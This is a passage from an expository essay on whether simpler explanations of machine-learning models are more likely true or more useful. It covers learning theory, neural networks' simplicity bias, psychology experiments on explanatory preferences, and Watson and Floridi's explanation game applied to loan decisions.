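David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible patterns. These "no-free-lunch" theorems also apply to methods that prefer simpler explanations.

Suppose $f$ accepts or rejects applicants based on seven yes-or-no facts, so there are $2^7=128$ kinds of applicant. An auditor has seen its decisions for 64 of them. There are $2^{64}$ ways to fill in the rest, and $f$ accepts any given unseen kind in exactly half of these. If all of them are equally likely, the simplest rule that fits the known cases will correctly predict half of the unseen ones on average, and so will the most complicated rule that fits.

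A related argument, which Sterkenburg traces to Hilary Putnam, shows that no single computer program can learn to predict every pattern a computer can generate. For any program that gives probabilities for the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the program gives a probability of one half or less. This sequence is easy to compute, yet the program never learns to predict it.

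Nearly all of the $2^{64}$ completions look like a string of coin tosses, and one could dismiss them because no lender would write such a model. Doing so relies on knowledge of lenders. Norton holds that every successful appeal to simplicity relies on such knowledge, and that "simplicity" merely stands in for particular facts about the subject. For example, an astronomer who fits a simple curve to a comet's path is relying on what is known about gravity.

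### What does learning theory justify?

Sterkenburg accepts that no method works everywhere but denies that a preference for simplicity must rest on a belief that the world is simple. He defends regularization, in which a learner adds a penalty for complexity to its error on the data, as LIME does with $\Omega$.

His argument concerns the capacity of classes of hypotheses, measured by their VC dimension, and not the simplicity of any one hypothesis. Suppose a learner arranges its hypotheses into 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. It could ignore the classes and choose whichever hypothesis fits the $m$ data points best. Its possible excess error, compared with the best hypothesis available, is then proportional to the first expression below. Or it could penalize hypotheses from later classes, in which case the second expression applies, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the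 earliest class that contains the best hypothesis:

$$\sqrt{\frac{100+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\qquad\qquad\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln 100+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

With 10,000 data points and $\delta=0.05$, the first expression is 0.101. The second is 0.057 if the best hypothesis is in the 25th class and 0.104 if it is in the 100th, which is about 2% worse than with no penalty. The penalty gives a better guarantee for 95 of the 100 classes, so a learner who doesn't know which class contains the best hypothesis could gain a lot by using it and would lose little at worst.

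Sterkenburg adds that an unlucky learner will probably find out, because the error on the data is a reliable guide to the true error for the early classes. A poor fit there suggests that the learner chose the classes badly. He also proves that choosing by fit alone can't provide such a guarantee when the whole collection has infinite VC dimension. He doesn't prove that only a penalty can, and he mentions that cross-validation, which tests hypotheses on data held back from training, might also work.

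Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022 and found that the penalty gave better guarantees in a "simple world" and worse ones in a "complex world". This might suggest that the penalty helps only if the world is simple. Sterkenburg, following the statistician Peter Grünwald, replies that the penalty is a strategy, and that a strategy can be clever even if we don't assume that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

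This is the most careful defence of the razor in machine learning, but it justifies less than people usually want. The learner chooses the order of the classes, and the usual order has no special status in the theory. A lender that put a small class of peculiar 100-input formulas first would get a guarantee of the same form. The theory supports committing in advance to a small set of candidates and giving them up only when the data require it, but it gives no reason to believe the shorter of two explanations that happen to be available.

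### Accepting an explanation without believing it

In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded instead that simplicity is a pragmatic virtue, which gives people a reason to use one empirically adequate theory rather than another but no reason to think it true. A theory is empirically adequate if it is correct about everything observable. On van Fraassen's view, called constructive empiricism, science aims at such theories. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it, but doesn't require believing what it implies about things nobody can observe.

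Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, apply this view to surrogates. They require a surrogate to agree with the black box on every recorded observation and to be revised whenever a new observation contradicts it. They don't claim that the surrogate reveals the black box's internal logic, because several surrogates with different logic can match the black box perfectly.

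One demonstration uses a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. The surrogate is a set of rules, each of which assigns a class based on ranges for a few measurements. To keep the rules readable, the algorithm starts with at most three measurements per rule, chosen by their LIME scores. If two abalone have the same values for the chosen measurements but the network puts them in different classes, no rule based on those measurements alone can match the network on both. The algorithm then allows a fourth measurement and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored observations, so it keeps the rules simple only while they fit those observations.

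This is a sensible policy for an auditor, but it treats the inside of a network too much like the things van Fraassen had doubts about, such as electrons, which nobody can see without instruments. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect its inside, and an engineer can change one unit and watch what happens. Experiments can therefore rule out some surrogates that have the right outputs but the wrong internal logic. Müller and colleagues move partway towards this approach by adding further measurements of the network, such as the LIME scores, to the record, although they still deny that these reveal its real reasoning.

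Agreement with the record is also a weaker standard than van Fraassen's, which covers observable events that nobody has observed yet. An operator who uses the surrogate to predict the network's next decision relies on the stronger standard. The counting bound applies here if the recorded cases are a random sample and the list of candidate rules was fixed in advance. A surrogate from a short list then deserves more confidence about the next abalone than one from a long list with the same perfect record. The limit of three measurements shortens the list, so it is useful for more than readability, at least until the algorithm has to relax it.

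### Does training favour simple functions?

If Norton is right, we have to study networks to find out whether simple explanations of them tend to be true. Large networks seem to contradict the advice to limit capacity. They can memorize random labels, and engineers often train them without an explicit penalty for complexity until they make no errors on the training data, yet they still predict new cases well.

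In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a preference for simple functions that is present before training. They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, so a function's complete table of outputs has only 128 bits. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by how far a standard compression method could shorten its table. "Refuse everyone" gives 128 identical bits and compresses very well, while a random table hardly compresses at all.

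The researchers gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. There are about $3\times10^{38}$ possible functions, so if all were equally likely, a given one would almost never appear twice. Instead, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancel:

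$$\underbrace{2^{K}}_{\text{number of functions}}\times\underbrace{2^{-K}}_{\text{probability of each}}=1$$

A random network was therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the preference for simple functions were slightly weaker, with each function's probability falling as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

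To test whether this preference causes good predictions, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the networks' initial parameters from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common in networks with one type of unit. They trained networks with the original and weakened preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those inputs, then tested them on the other 64. The network with the stronger preference made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

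Larger networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits behaved similarly. Their predictions got worse as the researchers weakened the preference for simplicity, and a stronger preference helped less when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels to make that task more complex. The researchers could not calculate the probabilities of individual functions for these networks, so the evidence for their explanation is less direct.

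Later work mostly supports the finding. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes evidence that common architectures with random parameters strongly favour simple functions. Engineers often penalize the overall size of a network's parameters during training, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that this penalty already very strongly favours functions that are simple in the sense of having short programs.

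A model's bias toward simple functions can also do harm. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work showing that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are so strongly biased toward simple functions that they fail to learn from certain specially constructed noisy data sets. It also cites a finding that this bias can widen performance gaps between groups of inputs, which should concern lenders.

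*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut that will fail on other data. The copyright tag in the horse pictures was such a shortcut, easy to describe but useless for recognizing horses in pictures from other sources. Training that favors simplicity can therefore make simple explanations of a model more often true while making the model less trustworthy.

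These results give someone explaining a network a reason based on measurement to favour simple hypotheses, which Solomonoff's prior did not. If two hypotheses about a network's complete table of outputs fit all the tests so far, the simpler table is more likely to be correct, because networks of this kind compute it more often. This reason applies only when comparing two particular hypotheses. Before any data come in, the cancellation makes "the network computes something simple" no more probable than "the network computes something complex". After training, the answer depends largely on the task, since Mingard and colleagues found that larger training sets drew the networks towards functions about as complex as the target.

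### A simple function can have a complicated mechanism

Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of the table of outputs, which records the network's output for each input but not how the network produces it. Many mechanisms can produce the same table.

Let $a$ mean that an applicant has a high income and $b$ that she has missed payments, and suppose a model accepts exactly those applicants for whom $a$ is true. It might read only $a$. Or it might first compute $c$, which is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and then accept when exactly one of $c$ and $b$ is true. The second step undoes the first, so the two models agree on every applicant. "The model goes by income alone" correctly describes the outputs of both, but the second model uses missed payments in both steps. If an engineer removed the second step as unnecessary, the model would refuse high earners and accept low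 earners among applicants who have missed payments.

The usual explanation of why networks favour simple functions is that an enormous number of parameter settings produce each one, which makes random sampling likely to find them. This doesn't imply that most of those settings produce the function through a simple mechanism, so it isn't a reason to expect the simpler of two possible mechanisms.

Training might be more likely than random sampling to produce a compact mechanism if it also keeps the parameters small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* cites a 2025 proof by Arthur Jacot that relates the size of a network's parameters to the size of the smallest logical circuit for the same function. A network with the smallest possible parameters might therefore have a compact mechanism, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily reach that minimum. An engineer with a short,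 accurate description of a network's outputs still has to test the network's internal parts before concluding that the network computes those outputs the same way.

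## Do people prefer simple explanations, and do they learn more from them?

People can like an explanation without being able to use it. Someone refused a loan may find the lender's letter satisfying and still guess wrongly what the model $f$ would do if she earned more. Psychologists have mostly studied which explanations people prefer, usually of illnesses or everyday events. Far fewer experiments test whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

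### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only spots. Treda therefore has either Tritchet's syndrome or both of the other diseases. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

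When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome. Anyone who assumes that the three diseases are equally rare should make the same choice, so this result alone doesn't show a preference for simplicity. If each disease affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and having one doesn't affect the chance of having another, then one alien in 15 has Tritchet's syndrome and only one in 225 has both of the others. Of the students who chose Tritchet's syndrome, 39% gave this kind of reason, saying it was the more likely explanation.

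Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers. In one version, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. The expected number with both Morad's disease and a Humel infection is

$$750\times\frac{268}{750}\times\frac{280}{750}\approx 100$$

so the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single disease. Even so, 67% of the students chose the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely, 39% still did.

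As a group, the students chose as if they had started with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the single disease and then properly accounted for the numbers. Those starting odds become 2 to 1 in its favour when the evidence is 2 to 1 against it, which matches the 67%. They imply 29% when the evidence is 10 to 1 against it, somewhat below the 39% who chose it. But the 4 to 1 figure describes how the group divided, and perhaps no individual student believed it. Each student made only one choice, and a student who simply wanted the likelier diagnosis would have picked two diseases in both versions.

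Much of the preference disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for people. When the odds were 3 to 2 against the single disease, 61% chose it. Only 17% did in a new group that was also told that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one reduced the share from 61% to 46%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most students could multiply two probabilities when a separate question asked them to, so they seem to have used simplicity in place of a calculation they did not think to do.

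The substitute can also affect what people remember. Lombrozo showed 108 students the aliens' test results, one disease at a time. The students then made a diagnosis and afterwards estimated how common each disease was. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the evidence was 2 to 1 against that disease, students who chose it estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8%.

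Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, propose a reason for such errors, which is that people ignore the causes an explanation says are absent. Their example is a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, while worn gears would cause the first and a winding malfunction the second. Suppose that each of these three conditions is present in 80% of such clocks, independently of the others. The probabilities of the two full explanations are

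$$\begin{aligned}\text{spring-plugs only:}&\quad 0.8\times0.2\times0.2=3.2\%\\ \text{gears and winding only:}&\quad 0.8\times0.8\times0.2=12.8\%\end{aligned}$$

The two-cause explanation is four times as likely, because it requires only one common condition to be missing. Someone who ignores the missing conditions compares 80% with 64% and prefers the single cause. In three studies with 982 people in total, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo stated the missing conditions in both explanations, and people still favoured the simpler one more than the probabilities justified. The bias shrank when the faults depended on those conditions being missing, or when their absence would have had other effects.

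By the same arithmetic, if "Tritchet's syndrome" meant only Tritchet's syndrome, the two-disease explanation in the 2 to 1 version was more than four times as likely as the one-disease explanation, and Lombrozo's students made a larger error by choosing the simpler one. Lombrozo assumed that each answer left open whether the unmentioned diseases were also present, partly because this was the more cautious way to measure the bias.

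### Which causes people count

In the alien diagnosis, the explanation with fewer causes also has fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo separated these two kinds of simplicity in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. In their version, Treda's symptoms appear only when an alien has both Tritchet's and Morad's diseases. An alien can develop those two separately, or can develop Hummel's disease, which may cause both. The explanation that Hummel's disease caused the other two involves three diseases but leaves only one unexplained, while the explanation that the two arose independently involves only those two but leaves both unexplained.

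Of the people who saw this version, 83% preferred the explanation with three diseases. Others saw a simple chain, in which Hummel's disease could cause Tritchet's disease, which caused the symptoms. In the chain, the longer and shorter explanations each leave one disease unexplained, and 44% of people chose the longer one. This experiment had only 36 people, but a second one replicated the result with 291 people, who saw a sample of 120 aliens with their diseases marked. In one condition, 36 of these aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's diseases without Hummel's, and 18 had all three. If people had chosen explanations in proportion to those frequencies, a third of them would have picked the three-disease explanation, but 69% did.

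In a third experiment, 168 people were asked to explain Treda's symptoms either before or after reporting how many aliens of each kind they had seen. When the sample had not favoured the three-disease explanation, people who chose it anyway remembered the sample as more favourable to it than it was, and this error was larger if they had explained first. The error was therefore at least partly caused by committing to the explanation.

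Pacer and Lombrozo suspect that people value a single root cause because it helps them predict and control its effects. In line with this, more people chose Hummel's disease when the sample showed that it reliably caused the other two. Only about half of the volunteers in these experiments passed the reading checks, so the results come from fairly careful readers. Few of them mentioned simplicity when justifying their choices.

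A preference for root causes could mislead people about a model. An applicant may well prefer "you fell ill, so your income dropped and you missed two payments" to "your income is low and you missed two payments", because the first explains both problems and leaves only the illness unexplained. But if $f$ has no input for illness, only the second describes what $f$ used.

### When people prefer complexity

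People often want more causes when they read about real events. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, contrast Lombrozo's findings with work that Zemla and colleagues published in 2017. One question in that work was why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt, another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine, and a third combined the first two.

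Ninety people each rated one answer to each of six such questions. For every question, the joined answer scored higher than the two separate answers taken together, and 75 of the 90 people gave joined answers higher ratings on average. Zemla and colleagues had also collected 24 explanations from a Reddit forum where users explain things in plain language. People rated these explanations higher when they contained more unexplained causes, with a correlation of 0.64. Pacer and Lombrozo found the reverse for alien diseases.

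Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict. Lombrozo's students had to decide which diseases Treda had, and the rules of the puzzle guaranteed that one disease was enough. Adding a second could only make the diagnosis less probable. Zemla and colleagues asked readers how good a piece of text was. The readers had little reason to doubt any of the causes in it, and each additional cause made the event seem better explained. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, supports the idea that the set-up matters. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as in the alien puzzle, and only modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect.

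Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people favour simpler explanations when judging prior probability and more complex ones when judging how well an explanation predicts the evidence. They asked about the two separately, using invented diseases of elves and other creatures. People answered on a scale from −5 (strongly favouring one disease) to +5 (strongly favouring two). The average was −2.19 for prior probability, but +1.41 when people judged whether a patient with one disease or a patient with two was more likely to develop both symptoms.

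People were told only that each disease "can cause" its symptoms, which gave them no reason for that second judgment. If every disease caused each of its symptoms half the time, independently, a patient would have a one in four chance of developing both symptoms, whether they had the one disease that causes both or the two diseases that cause one each. People seem to have assumed that more causes fit the evidence better.

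If people use complexity as a cue to how well an explanation fits the evidence, it should matter less when the fit is not in doubt. Johnson and colleagues compared diseases that always caused their symptoms with diseases that caused them only some of the time, adjusting the percentages so that the simple and complex explanations predicted the symptoms about equally well. The average preference was −3.81 when the diseases always caused their symptoms and between −2.48 and −3.00 when they did not, with negative scores favouring the simpler explanation. In another study, people expected single causes for physical events, such as abnormal ultraviolet waves, but not for social ones, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team. When Johnson and colleagues asked for the most likely explanation, the preference for a single cause was weaker for social events, but the average still favoured a single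 cause in every domain.

Lim and Oppenheimer reconcile the findings differently, suggesting that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They told 286 people stories about, for example, a university having a good year, with either one or three signs of its success. On a nine-point scale, people expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 5.59 when there were three signs and 4.95 when there was one. People also expected more complex explanations for stories that mixed good and bad news, even though these stories were no longer than the others. When 201 people wrote their own explanations, they used about 31 words for the three-sign stories and 26 for the one-sign stories, but gave nearly the same number of causes.

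Only one of the four studies measured how satisfied people were with actual explanations, and it gives the matching theory limited support. Among 523 people, each additional point of complexity in an explanation raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the more complex stories and by 0.24 points for the simpler ones. The matching theory predicts this larger effect for complex stories. But people also preferred more complex explanations for the simpler stories, which looks more like a general preference for fuller answers.

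A lender that studied its customers' preferences could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the task it gave them. Customers might prefer a single cause when choosing between rival diagnoses, but prefer the letter with more reasons when rating letters. Neither result would show that they understood $f$.

### Testing understanding by prediction

Researchers who study explanations of models often ask for ratings as well. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) describes an experiment by Maruf and colleagues on explanations of a model that classifies cars as acceptable or not. One kind of explanation named the features responsible and gave the number of similar cars the model accepted. Another aimed to make the prediction less surprising. People liked the two about equally and gave them similar ratings for completeness and for helping them understand. These ratings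 measure whether people felt they understood, which they can be wrong about.

A more direct test is to show people a new case and ask what the model will output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The model was a linear formula that predicted the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including floor area, numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway. The model used all eight facts for some people and only floor area and number of bathrooms for others. Within each group, half could see the formula with its weights and half saw only the model's predictions.

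The researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same price after rounding, so any difference between the groups came from how the model looked, not from what it predicted. The visible formulas were the models themselves, so an unfaithful surrogate could not have caused any failure to understand.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model and served as a comparison. The others practised on ten flats, seeing the model's prediction and then the real price. They went on to twelve new flats. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three measures:

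| What the researchers wanted to know | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Can people predict the model? | Distance between their guess and the model's prediction |
| Do they follow it when they should? | Distance between their own estimate and the model's prediction, on ordinary flats |
| Do they catch its mistakes? | The same distance, on two odd flats that the model priced far too high |

People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model best. This is good evidence for short explanations, because both hiding the formula and lengthening it made people's guesses worse. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, and on average would have done better without seeing the model's weights. In principle, they could have calculated every price exactly with eight multiplications and a sum. Like Alice with Bob's formula, they had a complete and accurate account of the model that they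 could not use, though theirs fitted on one screen. The researchers decided on this comparison between groups only after seeing the later results, so it is slightly weaker evidence.

Being able to predict the model did not help people judge when to rely on it. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to stay close to its predictions. But people who saw the two-input formula stayed no closer than people who saw eight inputs and no formula. In a third experiment, people gave estimates before and after seeing the model, and there was no meaningful difference in how far the two groups moved towards its predictions.

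The model priced the two odd flats, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, too high. People who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who did not, even though the formula gave them a clue to the error by showing that the model added money for every bathroom. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

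Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formulas distracted people from noticing that the flats were unusual. Two results support this. In the third experiment, people had to look at each flat and price it before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In a fourth experiment, some people also saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and for them seeing the formula did almost no harm.

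The participants were members of the public doing a short paid task. A valuer who used the same model every day might learn to spot its mistakes, but refused applicants are also members of the public, and most will read only one letter. The experiments also cast doubt on the hope that interpretable models will automatically make their users more careful, since a transparent formula with two inputs is about as simple as a useful model can be.

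### Length and coverage

The number of inputs is only one measure of an explanation's length. Lage and colleagues tested people on rules about aliens' meals and medicines, and also varied how long the rules were. People took longer to answer when the rules were longer, but the effect on their accuracy was much less clear. A longer rule may therefore only slow down a reader who is patient, while an applicant in a hurry may give up or guess.

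People can learn less from an explanation that has been shortened by leaving things out. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) studied explanations of a program that recommended songs, varying how sound the explanations were (how truthfully they described the program) and how complete. More complete explanations helped people understand how the program worked, and completeness helped more than soundness. People found heavily simplified, very unsound explanations more mentally demanding and trusted them less.

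The finding by Kulesza and colleagues is compatible with the experiment with the flats. Their more complete explanations covered more kinds of information about how the program reached its recommendations, while the eight-input formula added more weights of the same kind. People can often take in a new kind of fact more easily than six more weights. But the finding does count against the idea that cutting an explanation always makes it easier to use.

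These experiments support using explanations like the lender's two-input formula $g$ for prediction, but an applicant could not tell from $g$ that it goes badly wrong if her debts double. If the lender added weights for debts and every other input, she might be unable to use any of the formula. The fourth flat experiment suggests a simpler remedy, which is to keep the short formula and add a sentence saying that it does not apply to people with unusually large debts. To find out whether the letter works, the lender should give applicants a few invented cases, including one with large debts, and ask them what $f$ would decide.

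## How does Watson and Floridi's explanation game score an explanation?

Watson and Floridi's explanation game gives every explanation the players try three scores, for accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Relevance is included because an explanation can let a person predict a model perfectly without telling her anything she needs to know. In the game, Alice asks why a model $f$ gave a particular output, and Bob, who can run $f$ as often as he likes, only wants to help her. They cooperate over one or more rounds of questions and answers.

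In 2019, Murdoch and colleagues listed relevance to a human audience as a requirement. Watson and Floridi add a method from decision theory for calculating it.

### What the players bring

Alice has to supply a good deal before the game starts. If she is the applicant whom the lender refused, her list might look like this:

| What Alice supplies | Example |
|---|---|
| A contrastive question | Why did $f$ refuse me rather than accept me? |
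| A level of abstraction | Income and missed payments, not all 100 recorded facts |
| Choices | Take on extra work, or don't |
| Causal hypotheses | Low income alone kept me out, or something else did too |
| A prior | 50% for each hypothesis |
| Utilities | Extra work is worth 4 if income alone kept me out and −2 if not; no extra work is worth 0 |

The contrast matters because a true answer can address the wrong alternative. In Watson and Floridi's example of the network that reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, "it has no closed loops" helps explain why the network did not answer 8 or 9, but Alice wants to know why it did not answer 1.

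Bob supplies one or more families of candidate explanations, such as short linear formulas or rule lists, and a loss function. As in LIME, he also supplies a kernel, which gives more weight to cases close to Alice's. If he leaves out the kernel, the explanation is global. He may also have outside data about things $f$ does not use, such as race.

### A round of the game

1. Bob maps the problem into Alice's terms. He replaces the 100 facts with income and missed payments, and the model's scores with "accept" and "refuse".
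2. He runs $f$ on many applications, translates the results into those terms, and fits an explanation $g$ to them.
3. Alice asks what-if questions, such as what would happen if she earned £45,000. Bob answers from $g$ and tells her how large its error is.
4. From his answers, Alice forms her own model $h$ of how $g$ behaves.
5. She updates her beliefs about her hypotheses and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by her probabilities.

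Bob can try several maps, and several explanations for each map.

The first step becomes harder if Alice asks about something outside the model. Suppose she suspects that $f$ uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. Bob can't test this by changing her race, because $f$ has no such input. He needs outside data and a second model that predicts race from postcode, and any mistakes in that model carry over into his explanation. Watson and Floridi admit that Bob then faces the ordinary difficulties of studying society, which he avoids when he studies only $f$.

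The three scores are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{inaccuracy}&=\text{average error of } g \text{ in matching } f\\ \text{complexity}&=\text{average error of } h \text{ in matching } g\\ \text{irrelevance}&=-\max_{a\in A}\sum_{c\in C}P(c\mid E)\,u(a,c)\end{aligned}$$

where $A$ is the set of Alice's choices, $C$ her hypotheses, $u$ her utilities and $E$ everything she has learned from the round. The minus sign makes lower numbers better on all three scores.

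Suppose $g$ disagrees with $f$ on 8% of applications, $h$ disagrees with $g$ on 4%, and Alice is now 80% sure that income alone caused her rejection. Extra work has an expected utility of $0.8\times4+0.2\times(-2)=2.8$, which is more than 0, so she should do it. The explanation scores 0.08 for inaccuracy, 0.04 for complexity and −2.8 for irrelevance.

Bob's stated aim is for Alice to predict $f$, but none of the scores measures this directly. If both percentages refer to the same applications, Alice is wrong about $f$ on between 4% and 12% of them. It is 12% if her mistakes and Bob's fall on different applications, and 4% if each of hers cancels one of his. Measuring the two errors separately still helps Bob decide whether to correct the explanation or word it more clearly.

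### Thresholds and the Pareto frontier

The players can set limits $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ on the three scores and call an explanation satisfactory if it stays within all of them. On a three-dimensional graph of the scores, the satisfactory explanations lie in a box.

To compare explanations with one another, Watson and Floridi use Pareto dominance. One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. The explanations that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier, and Alice may pick any of them. Suppose Bob has three candidates:

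| Explanation | Inaccuracy | Complexity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-input formula | 0.05 | 0.10 | −2.8 |
| Two-input formula | 0.08 | 0.04 | −2.8 |
| Rule list | 0.09 | 0.06 | −2.8 |

The two-input formula dominates the rule list. Neither formula dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. But if the limits for inaccuracy and complexity are both 0.06, neither formula is satisfactory. The players must then relax a limit or start another round of the game with different inputs, perhaps a new level of abstraction or another family of explanations.

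Watson and Floridi give the three criteria equal weight but say that players could weight them differently. Any such weighting needs an exchange rate between errors and utilities, and the scale of Alice's utilities is arbitrary. If she doubled every number in her utility table, she would make the same choices, but her relevance scores would double. Pareto dominance avoids this problem because it never adds the scores.

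### When are the players sure to reach the frontier?

Watson and Floridi state three conditions under which the players will, with probability 1, converge on a Pareto frontier.

The families from which Bob draws $g$ and Alice draws $h$ must have finite VC dimension. The errors they measure then approach the true errors as they test more cases. This requirement excludes the one-parameter sine rule, which can fit arbitrarily large sets of labels. It doesn't guarantee small errors. If no two-input formula comes close to $f$, Bob will reliably find the best one available, but its error will still be large.

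The data must also determine the answer to every what-if question (in statistical terms, the effects must be identifiable). Questions about the model's own inputs meet this condition because Bob can rerun $f$. But if unrecorded causes link race to postcode, the data may fit several different answers to a question about race.

Finally, Alice must be rational, which means she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and maximizes her expected utility. Otherwise, the third score is undefined.

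The frontier they reach is the best for the inputs they started with, but a different map could give a better one. Finding a good map may take far too long. If Bob considers every subset of $p$ inputs, he has $2^p$ maps to try, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about $1.3\times10^{30}$ for a hundred. He may also want to combine inputs, and there are 115,975 ways to sort ten of them into groups. Watson and Floridi say Bob has to narrow the search to maps that might interest Alice, and that how to do so depends on the context. Biology and computer vision have customary groupings he could borrow, but other fields may have none.

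Watson and Floridi say that, apart from the map, a round takes polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) as long as each step does. That is a substantial assumption. For example, finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of data is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a faster search for the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the search guarantees only local optimality, which is weaker than global optimality.

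### The bank that lends to anyone white or wealthy

Watson and Floridi illustrate relevance with a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. Local law forbids discrimination by race but not by wealth. The bank refuses Alice, who is poor and black, and tells her it was because of her finances. That explanation is true, since the bank would have accepted her if she had been wealthy, but it would also have accepted her if she had been white.

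In the game, Bob offers two explanations. One is that the bank lends only to the wealthy, and the other is that it lends only to white people.

| Applicant | Bank's decision | "Wealth" | "Race" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy and white | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Wealthy and black | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Poor and white | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Poor and black | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

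Each explanation is wrong about one kind of applicant. If the four kinds are equally common, both have an inaccuracy of 0.25. Alice can predict either rule's output without mistakes, so both have a complexity of 0.

Alice has to decide whether to sue. Suing is worth −1 to her if wealth was the reason and 5 if race was, while not suing is worth 0 either way. She starts out thinking the two reasons equally likely, and Watson and Floridi stipulate that each explanation would make her 90% sure of the reason it gives. The expected utility of suing is then

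$$\begin{aligned}\text{after “wealth”:}&\quad 0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times5=-0.4\\ \text{after “race”:}&\quad 0.1\times(-1)+0.9\times5=4.4\end{aligned}$$

Her best action after "wealth" is not to sue, which is worth 0, while her best action after "race" is to sue, which is worth 4.4. The two explanations have the same inaccuracy and complexity, so "race" dominates "wealth".

Watson and Floridi call the bank's answer a case of counterfactual eclipse, in which attention to one true but irrelevant fact hides another that matters to the inquirer. They warn that if regulators checked only for accuracy and simplicity, a racist bank could escape blame whenever some other fact about its black applicants could also explain their rejection. They knew of no explanation method that explicitly protected against this.

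### Does the example need a third score?

Bob could give a better explanation. "The bank refuses people who are both poor and black" is only slightly longer, has no errors, and is just as easy for Alice to predict. Alice would also learn from it that race made a difference to her refusal.

Watson and Floridi's set-up does not allow this explanation, because it treats wealth and race as rival hypotheses when the bank uses both. If Alice instead asked whether her race made any difference, the full rule would make her certain that it did, and suing would be worth 5. The full rule would then dominate both of Bob's explanations, and a regulator who cared only about accuracy would have preferred it too.

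The eclipse therefore happens only when the explainer gives a single factor. Explainers often do this. A letter of refusal may give only the main reason, and a counterfactual explanation usually names a single change. If a model has 100 inputs, the full rule could be far too long for Alice to use. Somebody would then have to choose which part to tell her, and relevance is a sensible basis for that choice.

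Bob could take Alice's interests into account without using utilities. Her most important what-if question is whether the bank would have accepted her if she had been white, and the "wealth" explanation wrongly implies that it would not have. If Bob gave this question extra weight when measuring error, the "wealth" explanation would lose on accuracy alone.

*Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) discusses a similar loan and proposes a rule about what an explanation must contain. One such rule would require the bank to reveal that a white applicant with the same salary would have got the loan. This protects people who do not suspect discrimination. In the game, Alice has to list race among her hypotheses before an explanation that cites race can earn a better relevance score by confirming that hypothesis.

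### Good news and useful news

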